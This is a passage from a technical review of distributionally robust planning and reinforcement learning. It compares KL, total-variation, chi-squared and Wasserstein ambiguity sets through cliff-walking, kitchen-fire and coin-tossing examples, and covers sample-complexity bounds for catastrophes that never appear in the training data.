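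A finite set of states has a furthest state, so if values are bounded, the worst case is finite and the adversary cannot keep moving probability further away. The bound is usually loose here too. On the cliff, the steepest drop is 3,200 per unit of distance, from state 4 to the fall, and the bound gives 57.5 − 800 = −742.5. The actual worst case is −345, because only 5% of the probability starts in state 4. The choice of the furthest state can still strongly affect the result. If the flood planner caps the water level at $B$, the worst-case damage with order 1 is $\varepsilon B$, so doubling the cap doubles the damage.

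### Two outcomes and the link to CVaR

The match that Ganguly and Křetínský found between CVaR and the Wasserstein worst case for two outcomes comes from comparing two weights. The adversary raises the catastrophe's probability from $q$ to $q+\varepsilon/D$. CVaR at a level $\theta$ above $q$ gives the catastrophe a weight of $q/\theta$, since it makes up that share of the worst fraction $\theta$ of outcomes. The two weights are equal when

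$$\theta = \frac{q}{q+\varepsilon/D}.$$

For the sprint at 85% confidence, $q$ is 0.15 and $\varepsilon/D$ is about 0.42, so the worst case equals the average over the worst 26% of outcomes.

The matching level falls as $q$ falls. With $\varepsilon/D$ fixed at 0.1, it is 50% when $q$ is 0.1, about 9% when $q$ is 0.01 and about 1% when $q$ is 0.001. At $q=0$ the match fails, because no CVaR of the nominal model gives the catastrophe any weight.

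The dependence on $q$ also undermines Ganguly and Křetínský's interpretation of the result. They say the agent's uncertainty sets the CVaR tail level, which rises towards 1, or ordinary averaging, as the agent grows surer. Their plot holds $q$ fixed while the uncertainty shrinks. But in their bridge example, $q$ is the agent's remaining doubt about the opponent, so it shrinks too, and faster than the radius. The matching tail level for a sprint therefore falls instead of rising, from 33% at 70% confidence to 26% at 85% and 15% at 99%. The adversary's extra probability does still vanish as the agent becomes certain.

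Ganguly and Křetínský point out that, with three or more states, the adversary favours moving probability that starts near bad states, whereas ordinary CVaR does not depend on distance.

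## How does the choice of set change the plan over many steps?

The examples so far involve a single uncertain move. Most plans contain many, and with a rectangular set the adversary can shift probability again at each one. Small differences in the penalty per step can then change which route the planner takes.

### Two routes past a cliff

A robot can reach its destination by two routes. The edge route takes 10 steps, each landing 1 cell from a cliff, and the detour takes 14 steps, each landing 4 cells from it. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 1,000 and ends the run. Under the nominal model, every move goes as intended, so a fall has probability zero. All three ambiguity sets have a radius of 0.01 per step, with Wasserstein distance measured in cells.

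Suppose the adversary can cause a fall with probability $p$ at each step. The robot gets as far as step $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$, and that step then costs $1 + 1{,}000p$ on average. The expected cost of a route with $n$ steps is therefore

$$(1+1{,}000p)\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p)^{k-1} = (1+1{,}000p)\,\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}.$$

The KL ball around a deterministic move contains only the nominal model, so the probability $p$ of a fall is 0 on both routes. The total-variation (TV) adversary can give the fall a probability of 0.01 from anywhere. The Wasserstein adversary can give it a probability of 0.01 from the edge, but only 0.01/4 = 0.0025 from the detour.

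| Set | Fall chance per step, edge | Fall chance per step, detour | Cost of edge route | Cost of detour | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or KL | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 | Edge |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 105.2 | 144.4 | Edge |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 105.2 | 48.2 | Detour |

The KL planner ignores the cliff. The TV planner accounts for it but prefers the edge more strongly than the non-robust planner does, by a margin of 39.2 compared with 4. Only the Wasserstein planner takes the detour, at any radius from about 0.0006 to the 0.01 used here.

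The adversary does the most damage by using its radius to make the robot fall. Pushing the robot back one cell adds at most about 11 to the remaining cost, whereas a fall adds more than 230 per cell of distance, even when the robot is on the detour.

This example simplifies by keeping every landing the same distance from the cliff. On a real grid, a robot that starts and finishes beside the cliff would have to walk away from the edge and come back. A 14-step detour could go two rows further out, with most landings 3 cells from the cliff and the last only 1 cell away. Its Wasserstein cost would be about 68.9, still well below that of the edge route.

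### Total variation shortens the horizon

When a move leads with certainty to $s'$, the TV adversary leaves $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability there and sends $\varepsilon$ to the worst state. With the same radius for every action, the robust backup becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)\,V(s')\,\big] + \gamma\,\varepsilon\,V_{\min},$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst state. This is an ordinary backup with a smaller discount factor and a constant penalty. On the two routes, each step costs 11 instead of 1, and the planner multiplies the cost of the remaining steps by 0.99.

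The penalty depends on the number of steps, not on where they land. When all moves are certain, a TV planner therefore takes the shorter of two routes like these at any radius below 1, however bad the fall is. If a fall cost 1,000,000, the edge route would cost about 95,600 and the detour about 131,300.

In a task that never ends, every policy incurs the constant penalty forever, so the penalty doesn't affect how policies compare, but the smaller discount factor still does. With a radius of 0.01 and no other discounting, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its nominal value. The planner therefore gives less weight to distant rewards, which may have nothing to do with avoiding the catastrophe.

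### Wasserstein penalises landing near a steep drop

A Wasserstein adversary starting from a certain next state $s'$ looks for the steepest drop in value per unit of distance from that state:

$$G(s') = \max_{y \ne s'} \frac{V(s')-V(y)}{d(s',y)}.$$

If some state is worse than $s'$, and the radius is no larger than the distance to the state that gives this maximum, the backup is

$$V(s) = \max_a\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\big(V(s') - \varepsilon\,G(s')\big)\,\big].$$

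The planner therefore penalizes landing close to something much worse. On the detour this penalty is just under 0.01 × 1,000/4 = 2.5 per step, and on the edge it is just under 10. Robot designers often manually add a penalty for passing near obstacles. Here the radius, the ground metric and the harm done by a fall determine its size.

The planner's choice of route depends on measuring $G$ from the state where the robot lands. In their companion paper, Ganguly and Křetínský give a closed form for small radii that instead uses the steepest slope between any two states. Here that slope is 1,000 per cell, from the end of the edge route to the fall. Their formula would add a penalty of 10 to every step of both routes, for totals of 110 and 154, and the planner would take the edge route. This is the wrong slope to use, because it removes the sensitivity to distance that led them to choose the Wasserstein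 ball.

Their formula is exact when the steepest slope starts at a state with positive nominal probability and the radius is too small to move all the probability out of that state. In the five-state cliff example, this holds up to a radius of 0.0125, at which the adversary has moved all of state 4's 0.05 probability over the edge. If the nominal model gave state 4 no probability, the formula would overstate the penalty at every positive radius. The dual formula that penalizes each unit of distance has no such restriction, so it is safer to program.

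### Adding distance to total variation by hand

The total-variation (TV) radius can vary, however, as it did when the car's owner gave parking a smaller one. If the designer sets it to 0.01 on the edge and 0.0025 on the detour, the TV costs become 105.2 and 48.2, the same as the Wasserstein costs. More generally, when moves are certain and the fall is the adversary's best target, a TV radius of $\varepsilon/D$ at distance $D$ from the fall gives the same plan as a Wasserstein radius of $\varepsilon$.

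The designer could also keep one radius and limit where the adversary can send the robot. Suppose the adversary can move the robot at most one cell from its intended cell. The robot then cannot fall in a single step from the detour, and the detour's cost is only slightly above 14, while the edge route still costs 105.2.

Both repairs work, and either may be easier than defining a distance between every pair of states. They also let the designer rule out a particular transition, which is impossible with a ground metric whose distances are all finite. But as in the car example, the designer still has to supply the geometry, through either the radii or the list of reachable states.

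### A fresh radius at every step

The worst-case chance of falling at some point is 9.6% on the edge route, although the radius is only 0.01. Over longer runs the effect is much larger. A shift of 0.0003 per step, repeated over 1,000 steps, gives a chance of catastrophe of

$$1 - 0.9997^{1000} \approx 26\%.$$

To keep that chance at 1% over the same run, the designer would need a shift of about 0.00001 per step. The result also depends on the length of each time step. If the 10 steps of the edge route are split into 20 half-length steps and the fall chance per step stays at 0.01, the overall chance of falling rises from 9.6% to 18.2%, although the robot walks the same path.

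Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, describe two situations in which a planner might use a fresh radius at every step. This model is accurate when a real opponent can change the disturbances from step to step, but too cautious when the disturbances follow a fixed distribution that the planner doesn't know. They accept this caution because it makes computation easier, which is the usual reason for using rectangular sets.

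To limit the total shift along the edge route, the designer has to link the adversary's choices across cells. Making the adversary choose the same transition probabilities on every visit to a cell would not help, because the robot lands in each of the ten cells only once and a rectangular set still allows a separate shift in each.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* includes a non-rectangular set called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how many states can deviate from the nominal model. If only one landing on each route could deviate, the worst case would be a deviation at the last one. Total variation would then add 10 to the cost of each route, giving 20 for the edge route and 24 for the detour. Under Wasserstein, the edge route would cost 20 and the detour 16.5. Each planner would choose the same route as before, so their disagreement does not depend on compounding. But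 compounding explains why the edge route's advantage under total variation grew from 4 to 39.2, since with one deviation the gap is 4 again.

Ganguly and Křetínský limit the accumulated caution differently, by shrinking the radius as the agent learns. They test this on a five-state corridor where moving forward can lead to failure only if a hidden storm is present. They compare the agent's worst-case value with the value it could expect if it knew the weather. The gap is 8.4 when the agent considers storm and calm equally likely, 4.4 when it is 95% sure of calm, and zero when it is certain. This works well if the agent's beliefs are reliable, but an agent that wrongly concludes the weather is calm also loses its protection against the storm.

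### Adding noise to a cliff-walking benchmark

In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) tested robust planning with a KL ball on Cliff Walking, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Its moves are normally deterministic, so a KL ball of any radius would have left the plan unchanged. To create a distributional uncertainty set around the nominal model, they first made the moves random. The agent goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, to each side with probability 0.04, and backwards with probability 0.02.

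The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal, and −10 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The discount factor is 0.8 and the KL radius is 0.4 for each state and action. With this radius, the adversary can raise a 4% chance of slipping sideways over the edge to about 31%, and a 2% chance of slipping backwards to about 24%.

The best plan under the nominal model runs along the cliff despite the small chance of falling, while the best plan under the worst-case model tends to avoid the cells next to it. Wang and colleagues then trained an agent without giving it the worst-case model. At each step, their method draws five possible next states from the nominal model and picks one, favouring those with low values. The learned policy closely resembled the robust one.

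The experiment shows that a KL planner can avoid a cliff, but in large part because of the added noise. The noise gives falling a positive nominal probability. Because a slip moves the agent only one cell, the noise also lets the planner identify which cells are close to the edge.

This second part matters when choosing between the two routes. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a one-cell slip towards the cliff. With a KL radius of 0.01, the adversary can raise that chance to about 0.38%. The edge route then has a cost of about 47, while the detour's cost is still just over 14 because a single slip there leaves the robot 3 cells from the edge. The KL planner therefore now takes the detour.

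Now suppose instead that the 1 in 10,000 chance is of a direct fall from any cell. The adversary can again raise it to about 0.38%, but now on both routes. The edge route still has a cost of about 47, while the detour has a cost of about 65, so the KL planner chooses the edge again. To produce a sensible route, the noise model must therefore not only give disaster a small positive probability but also make it more likely from nearby cells than from distant ones. A ground metric contains the same geometric information.

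### Solving the Wasserstein problem

The simplest algorithm, robust value iteration, keeps repeating the robust backup. With a discount factor below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most that factor. In the corridor test, where the factor was 0.9, Ganguly and Křetínský measured a rate of 0.90.

Most of the computation goes into the adversary's linear program, which the planner has to solve for every state and action. If the agent also tracks a belief, as in Ganguly and Křetínský's method, the planner has to solve a separate program in each sweep for every combination of state, action and point on a grid of beliefs.

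The dual takes less computation because the planner searches only over the fee. For each trial fee, it checks every state in the model to find the worst replacement for each possible outcome of a move. If the model has 1,000 states, that takes 5,000 comparisons for a move with 5 possible outcomes and 1,000 for a move with one.

Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, used the dual to build an early learning algorithm for Wasserstein sets. It is an actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of how good each state is (the critic). They tested it on Cart-Pole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

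They also derive how fast the worst-case cost rises with the radius. Their formula, the discount factor times the optimal fee, treats the costs of the next states as fixed. But a larger radius raises those costs too, because the adversary can use it again at every later step. On the edge route, a small increase in the radius raises the total cost by about ten times its effect at the first step alone. Anyone who used the formula to choose a radius for a long plan would badly underestimate how much that radius raises the cost.

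Learning algorithms face a further difficulty because the worst-case model depends on the policy. If the robot takes a different route, the adversary attacks different steps. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) address this in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*. They use a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return. They prove that, when the worst-case model is unique, the algorithm can hold it fixed while calculating that direction. The algorithm finds the new worst case after the policy has changed. If several models tie for worst, the rate of improvement in a given direction is the lowest of the rates under those models.

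The paper's actor-critic version works on samples from the nominal model. It replaces each sampled next state with the worst alternative under the current penalty for moving it, then estimates the gradient at those replacements. For problems with finitely many states, the paper also gives an exact method whose worst-case return never falls between iterations. This method provably approaches policies that no small change can improve to first order, although a very different policy might still be better.

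### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

In a test by Hafsi and colleagues, an agent sees the number of heads in a block of ten coin tosses, then either bets on whether the next block will have more or fewer heads or abstains. A correct bet earns 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. The ground metric is the difference in the number of heads.

Without robustness, the agent bets in every state except five heads. At a radius of 0.5 it bets only after 0 to 2 or 8 to 10 heads, and at a radius of 1 only after 0, 1, 9 or 10. At a radius of 2 it never bets, even after a block with no heads, when the next block of a fair coin has more heads 99.9% of the time. At that radius, the adversary can move enough probability from low numbers of heads to zero heads to make the bet lose 52% of the time.

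The learned policies matched those from earlier work. In simulations with biased coins, a larger radius made profits steadier across different biases but lower when the nominal model was nearly right. The test provides little evidence about unforeseen catastrophes, though, because every number of heads from 0 to 10 has positive nominal probability, and a KL adversary could also make any of them more likely.

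Another test in the same paper shows that a Wasserstein set does not always include unseen outcomes. In this test, the planner controls a system with random noise, and the nominal noise distribution comes from a sample. The adversary may move probability only among the sampled noise values, so it cannot produce a disturbance larger than any in the sample, whatever the radius. Hafsi and colleagues' benchmark lets the adversary move the noise to any value. Whether a Wasserstein planner can account for an unseen catastrophe therefore depends on which outcomes the adversary may move probability to.

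Chen, Li and colleagues test planning with little data more directly. A controller has 12 time steps to bring a room's temperature to between 24.4 and 24.6 degrees while keeping it between 23 and 26. At each step, random noise changes the temperature by up to 0.12 degrees in either direction. The controller is given the noise limits but not the distribution, which it estimates from 1 to 40 samples. They ran 100 trials for each sample size. A trial succeeds if the resulting policy meets the goal with probability at least 0.9 under the true distribution.

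| Samples | Wasserstein radius | Success rate, robust | Success rate, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

Robustness helps most when there is only one sample. A KL ball would give no protection in that case, whereas a Wasserstein ball also allows noise values near the one observed.

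The success rates are better than the theory guarantees. The guarantee requires the true distribution to lie inside the ball, which happens in about 82% of cases with one sample and a radius of 0.1. With 40 samples, the estimated distribution is typically about 0.012 away from the true one, more than twice the radius used there, so the guarantee usually does not apply. The robust policies still succeeded in every trial, perhaps because the true noise was much less harmful than the worst distribution in the ball. The result is encouraging for ordinary noise, but it doesn't show that such a small radius would protect against a rare disaster.

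Chen, Li and colleagues also test a faster method for problems where the system only has to stay safe. It searches for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. In one example the certificate starts at 0.96 or more and can lose up to 0.0015 per step in the worst case, so the guaranteed probability over 40 steps is 0.96 − 0.06 = 0.90. In 10,000 simulated runs with each policy, the system stayed safe 99.3% of the time with a radius of 0.1 and 91.8% with a radius of 0.01. The designer still has to allow for the accumulated loss, since the same loss per step over 400 steps would reduce the guaranteed probability to 0.36.

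## Can an agent learn a robust plan without ever visiting the catastrophe?

In every example so far, the planner knew the value of each state in advance, including the fall. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate both probabilities and values from what happens in its training environment, which serves as the nominal model. To compute a total-variation (TV) or Wasserstein worst case, it needs the value of a catastrophe that never occurs there. That value depends partly on how well the agent would act after the catastrophe, and it has had no chance to practise.

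Theorists score such an agent by its regret, which is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy the agent used. If the agent learns, the gap shrinks and total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, whereas linear growth means the gap never closes.

### Two kitchens that look the same in training

Lu and colleagues prove that with a TV ball, sometimes no algorithm can close the gap. Their example has two states, two actions and three steps. It is like a robot cooking in a kitchen that is either normal, which earns 1 per step, or on fire, which earns 0. In training, a normal kitchen always stays normal. The robot has a lid and a blanket for putting out fires. The better tool puts out a fire within one step with probability $p$, and the other does so with a lower probability $q$. The better tool is the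 lid in one possible world and the blanket in the other.

Take $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$ and a TV radius of $\rho = 0.1$. Working backwards from the last step gives these worst-case values:

| Step | Normal kitchen | Fire, better tool | Fire, worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

At step 1 the kitchen is normal, and the adversary starts a fire with probability 0.1. The plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 if the robot uses the better tool in a fire and 2.75 if it uses the worse one. The difference of 0.04 is $\rho(p-q)$.

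The robot never sees a fire in training, so its data are the same in both worlds. If it plans to use the lid with probability $x$, it is wrong with probability $1-x$ in one world and $x$ in the other. These probabilities average one half, so over $K$ episodes its expected regret is at least $\rho(p-q)K/2$ in at least one of the worlds. In the kitchen, this bound is 0.02 per episode, no matter how many episodes the robot trains for.

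Lu and colleagues chain $H$ copies of the example together to show how regret depends on the length of an episode. The kitchen resets between copies, so a mistake in one does not affect the next. For some instance, regret is then at least $\rho(p-q)HK/2$, a bound proportional to the radius, the horizon and the number of episodes.

The robot loses nothing during training, because regret here measures worst-case value and no fire ever breaks out. The permanent gap is less than 1% of the plan's value, but it grows with the difference between the outcomes of the right and wrong tools. If the right tool yielded 1,000 and the wrong one −50,000, the same guess would lower the worst-case value by 0.02 × 51,000 = 1,020 per episode.

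The problem also arises with Wasserstein distance. If the two states are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the TV distance, so the same bound holds for a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$.

Lu and colleagues call this obstacle the curse of support shift, because the worst-case model has a different support from the training environment. They point out that the obstacle can remain even when every state has positive probability in training. If a normal kitchen caught fire with probability $2^{-H}$ in training, the agent would still need exponentially many episodes to learn which tool to use. With a horizon of $H = 30$, a fire would occur about once in a billion steps.

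### Starting the simulator in the fire

The difficulty disappears if the agent can start a simulator in any state. It can then start with the kitchen on fire, try each tool twenty times, and pick the better one with a probability above 99%. This works because the training environment gives zero probability only to a fire starting, so the agent can still estimate the probabilities of what happens during one.

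Most of the earlier theory of robust reinforcement learning assumed this kind of access, or a stored dataset that covers the states a worst-case model might reach. For the car's owner, such a dataset might be other drivers' accident records. Both require that somebody has already modelled or recorded the catastrophe. A simulator with no physics of fire can't start from a state where the car is on fire, and one that includes fire may model it badly if its makers never expected a simulation to reach that state.

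### Writing off the worst state

The usual fix is to assume that the agent can earn no reward after a catastrophe. It enters a fail state, which gives zero reward for every action and leads only to itself or to other fail states. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth less than a fail state. Lu and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, that the lowest worst-case value of any state is zero.

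The only part of the TV dual that refers to unvisited states is the lowest value, $\min V$. With that set to zero, the worst-case next-state value becomes

$$\max_{\tau \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_P[\min(V,\tau)] - \rho\,\tau,$$

and the agent can estimate the average from ordinary training data. Lu and colleagues' algorithm counts transitions, adds a bonus to actions it has tried only a few times, and then plans with this formula. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, it comes within $\Delta$ of the best worst-case value after about

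$$\min\{H,\,1/\rho\}\;\frac{H^2 S A}{\Delta^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The agent therefore needs less data when the radius is larger. With 100-step episodes and a radius of 0.1, the first factor is 10 instead of 100. As on the routes past the cliff, the TV adversary shortens the horizon, here to about ten steps. At a radius of zero, the bound matches the best possible bound for ordinary reinforcement learning.

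He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, explain why the fail-state assumption works. The TV adversary moves probability only towards fail states, so no other state becomes more likely than it was in training. A state the agent rarely visited stays rare in the worst case, and a mistake there reduces the return only slightly. The agent can't make a mistake in a fail state, because every action there gives the same return.

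Under this assumption, the catastrophe still lowers the plan's worst-case value. If a kitchen fire were a fail state, the robot's plan would have a worst-case value of 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, compared with 3 under the nominal model. An agent can therefore learn a plan that accounts for a catastrophe it has never visited, provided that somebody tells it the catastrophe's value.

This assumption suits a walking robot that falls over and cannot get up, but it suits a kitchen fire poorly, because a fire that the robot puts out quickly does little harm. Treating the fire as hopeless is still safe in the sense that it gives 2.71, a valid lower bound on the true worst-case value of 2.79. But it hides the value of being prepared. If every fire is worth zero with or without a lid within reach, the robot will never give up even a little reward to keep the lid there.

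Lu and colleagues also show that a state can have a worst-case value of zero without being a true fail state. If the agent's probability of escape is no larger than the radius, the adversary can reduce it to zero. With a radius of 0.1, a lid that works 8% of the time adds nothing to the worst-case value, so the robot's worst case is no worse if it doesn't know about the lid. The assumption therefore does the most harm when the right response would usually contain the catastrophe.

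Lu and colleagues' own application has this problem. A shop orders stock under uncertain demand, and if its unfilled orders exceed a set limit, the model moves it to a fail state and charges the maximum cost in every remaining period. A real shop could place a large order and recover. Lu and colleagues accept the fail state as a cautious simplification, which is probably reasonable when the limit is high enough that a shop exceeding it would lose its customers. However, the learned policy gives no useful guidance to a shop that has just passed the limit.

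### Why KL and chi-squared sets need no fail state

The KL ball around a normal kitchen contains only the nominal model, so every policy has a worst-case value of 3. The robot therefore has zero regret from its first episode, even though it has learned nothing about fires. The same is true with Pearson's chi-squared divergence, which also has an infinite growth constant.

Even the repair for total variation keeps unvisited states out of the learning problem. Lu and colleagues prove that, when the lowest value is zero, the TV worst case equals $1-\rho$ times the worst case over a different set, in which no outcome has more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times its nominal probability. Distributions in this set, which is also used to define conditional value-at-risk, give unvisited states zero probability. The agent therefore learns about the states it can visit and uses the fixed factor $1-\rho$ to account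 for the chance of ending up elsewhere.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) explicitly assumes, "without loss of generality", that every model in the ambiguity set has its support inside that of the nominal model. The paper notes that KL and chi-squared sets satisfy this automatically, while total-variation sets need an extra assumption. Under this condition, it gives an algorithm for problems too large for a table of states, with regret bounds that do not depend on the number of states. But the condition does lose generality for unseen catastrophes, because it excludes every model that gives positive probability to a catastrophe the nominal model considers impossible.

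### States that are rare but possible

A KL agent still has to learn about every state it can reach with positive probability, however small. The table shows how much an adversary with a radius of 0.25 can raise the probability of a rare outcome, with two other sets added to the earlier KL figures.

| Nominal probability | KL | Pearson chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 1.7% | 25.1% |
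| 1 in a million | 2.7% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.1% | 0.00005% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The way each column falls is informative, but the equal radii do not make the columns comparable in size. An agent that tries an action a million times has a 37% chance of missing an outcome with probability 1 in a million. Missing it changes the worst case by at most 0.05% of the value at stake under chi-squared, but the error can be 2.7% under KL, and more data reduces it very slowly. This is why guarantees for KL usually depend on the smallest positive nominal probability of any transition. Once the agent has seen every possible outcome often enough, it can no longer make this error.

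He et al. measure the difficulty with a visitation ratio $C$. For each policy, step and state, they divide the chance of being in that state under the worst-case model by the chance of being there in training, and $C$ is the largest result. In the kitchen example with a total-variation ball, the worst-case chance of a fire is positive and the training chance is zero, so the ratio is infinite. In a small three-step test, also with total variation, the learned policy fell further short of the best one as they made some states harder to reach in training.

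*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) gives bounds that use neither fail states nor a visitation ratio. The next table compares the results for learning by trial and error, leaving out constants and logarithms. In it, $p$ is the smallest positive nominal probability, and $\rho$ is the radius in each ambiguity set's own units.

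| Set | Condition | Episodes to come within $\Delta$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | None | No number is enough in some cases | Lu and colleagues |
| Total variation | Lowest value is zero | $\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,H^2SA/\Delta^2$ | Lu and colleagues |
| Total variation | Ratio at most $C$ | $C\,S^3AH^4/\Delta^2$ | He and colleagues |
| Chi-squared | Ratio at most $C$ | $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2\,C\,S^3AH^4/\Delta^2$ | He and colleagues |
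| Chi-squared | None stated | $(1+\rho)\,H^4SA/\Delta^2$ | Ghosh and colleagues |
| KL | Ratio at most $C$ | $\big(1+\tfrac{H\sqrt S}{\rho p}\big)^2\,C\,SAH^2/\Delta^2$ | He and colleagues |
| KL | Known lower bound on $p$ | $e^{2H^2}H^4SA/(p\,\rho^2\Delta^2)$ | Ghosh and colleagues |

The chi-squared regret bound without a visitation ratio seems too low to be correct. He et al. prove that for each of total variation, KL and chi-squared, some problems with $A$ actions have a visitation ratio of $2^{2A}$ and regret at least on the order of $2^A\sqrt K$. A simple coin-tossing game shows the conflict between the two results.

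Suppose each episode is up to 100 tosses of a fair coin. The first tail ends it safely with a reward of 1. After 100 heads, the agent faces an emergency in which one of two actions earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing. In training, this happens about once in $10^{30}$ episodes. A chi-squared radius of 1 lets the adversary make every toss come up heads, so in the worst case the emergency is certain and the reward depends on a choice between two actions the agent has never tried. For an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives about 4 trillion episodes, which is far too few to expect even one emergency, so the bound can't hold for every problem.

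A KL radius of about 0.69 gives the adversary the same power over the coin. The KL bound still holds, but only because its factor $e^{2H^2}$ is so large. The smallest transition probability here is ½, so the emergency is rare only because reaching it takes many ordinary steps in a row. Ghosh and colleagues are thus too optimistic when they write that rarely visited states cause no trouble for KL and chi-squared sets. These sets do have a weaker advantage over total variation, which is that every state that matters to their worst case has some chance of appearing in training, so enough episodes will eventually reveal it. Under total variation, even unlimited training may not reveal every state that matters.

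### The smallest positive probability

With a simulator that can start anywhere, the agent no longer has to wait for a lucky run of heads, but rare outcomes of a single action still matter. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give the tightest bounds so far for KL in this setting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a radius of at most 1, the agent needs about

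$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}\left(\min\Big\{e^{2\rho/p},\;1+\frac{2\sqrt\rho}{p},\;\frac{2}{p}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

samples, again without constants and logarithms. The fraction in front is the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the bracket is the extra factor for robustness. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a radius of 0.1, the bracket is about 10 if the smallest probability is 0.1, and about 640 if it is 0.001. For a radius below both $p$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, robustness requires no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant.

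Some dependence on $1/p$ is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\rho^2/p$ for $p$ up to 1/8 and radii between $1-\gamma$ and $\ln(1/p)$. This result is better evidence than the KL lower bound from Ghosh and colleagues, whose paper has $p$ in the denominator in one place and $1-p$ in another. Their proof sketch leads to the $1-p$ version, which does not grow as $p$ shrinks.

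When the radius is at least $\ln(1/p)$, the KL worst case is the worst next state with positive nominal probability, so the agent needs to know only which outcomes can happen, not how likely they are. This takes about $SA/p$ samples, regardless of the desired accuracy. To have a 99% chance of seeing an action's 1-in-1,000 outcome at least once, the agent must sample that action about 4,600 times.

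All of these formulas count only positive probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe has a nominal probability of 1 in a billion and every other transition has a probability of at least 0.01. The factor $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest positive probability, is then a billion. If the training environment's designer sets the catastrophe's probability to zero, the factor drops to at most 100, and the guarantee for a KL agent needs up to ten million times less data. The agent no longer has to find the catastrophe, because absolute continuity excludes events with zero nominal probability from its worst case. For the same reason, its plan does not account for the harm the catastrophe would do.

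## Which set and what radius suit a catastrophe absent from the data?

A long record without a catastrophe makes a high catastrophe rate unlikely. A sensible ambiguity set should include at least the rates that remain plausible given that record.

### What an empty record rules out

If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is $(1-p)^n$. An event with probability $10^{-4}$ is therefore missing from 10,000 samples 37% of the time. A planner needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

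The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate after an empty record. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing nothing drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 samples the bound is about 0.03%. For the car's owner, who has forty months of records and no brake failure, it is 7.2%. A failure would cost her 51,000, so her records are compatible with an expected loss of almost 3,700 a month. She would need about 2,550 months without a failure, more than 200 years, to bring that figure down to 60, the price of a service.

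The bound applies only to the process that produced the data, so runs of a simulator without brake physics do not count.

### Which balls can contain the true model

If brake failure is possible but absent from the sample, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth} \,\|\, \text{sample})$ is infinite, so no KL ball around the sample contains the truth. The other distances stay small. If the true chance of brake failure is 1 in 10,000 per month and the sample is otherwise right, the total-variation (TV) distance is 0.0001, the likelihood divergence is almost the same, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.0001 times the distance to brake failure.

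A KL ball around the records can contain the true distribution only if the records include a failure, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 a month, forty months of records include one only 4% of the time. The ball then contains the true distribution at most 4% of the time, even if the owner chose its radius for 95% confidence.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that when the outcome is continuous, such as a temperature or a water level, a KL ball around a finite sample contains the true distribution with probability zero. The sample puts all its probability on finitely many points, and a distribution with a density gives those points none. For the same reason, the likelihood divergence is infinite and the TV distance is 1, its maximum. Of these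 four, only the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the sample grows. To use a likelihood or TV ball, a planner first has to group the outcomes into finitely many states.

### Setting the radius from the sample

For smooth φ-divergences, Love and Bayraksan use a rule from large-sample statistics:

$$r = \frac{\varphi''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95}.$$

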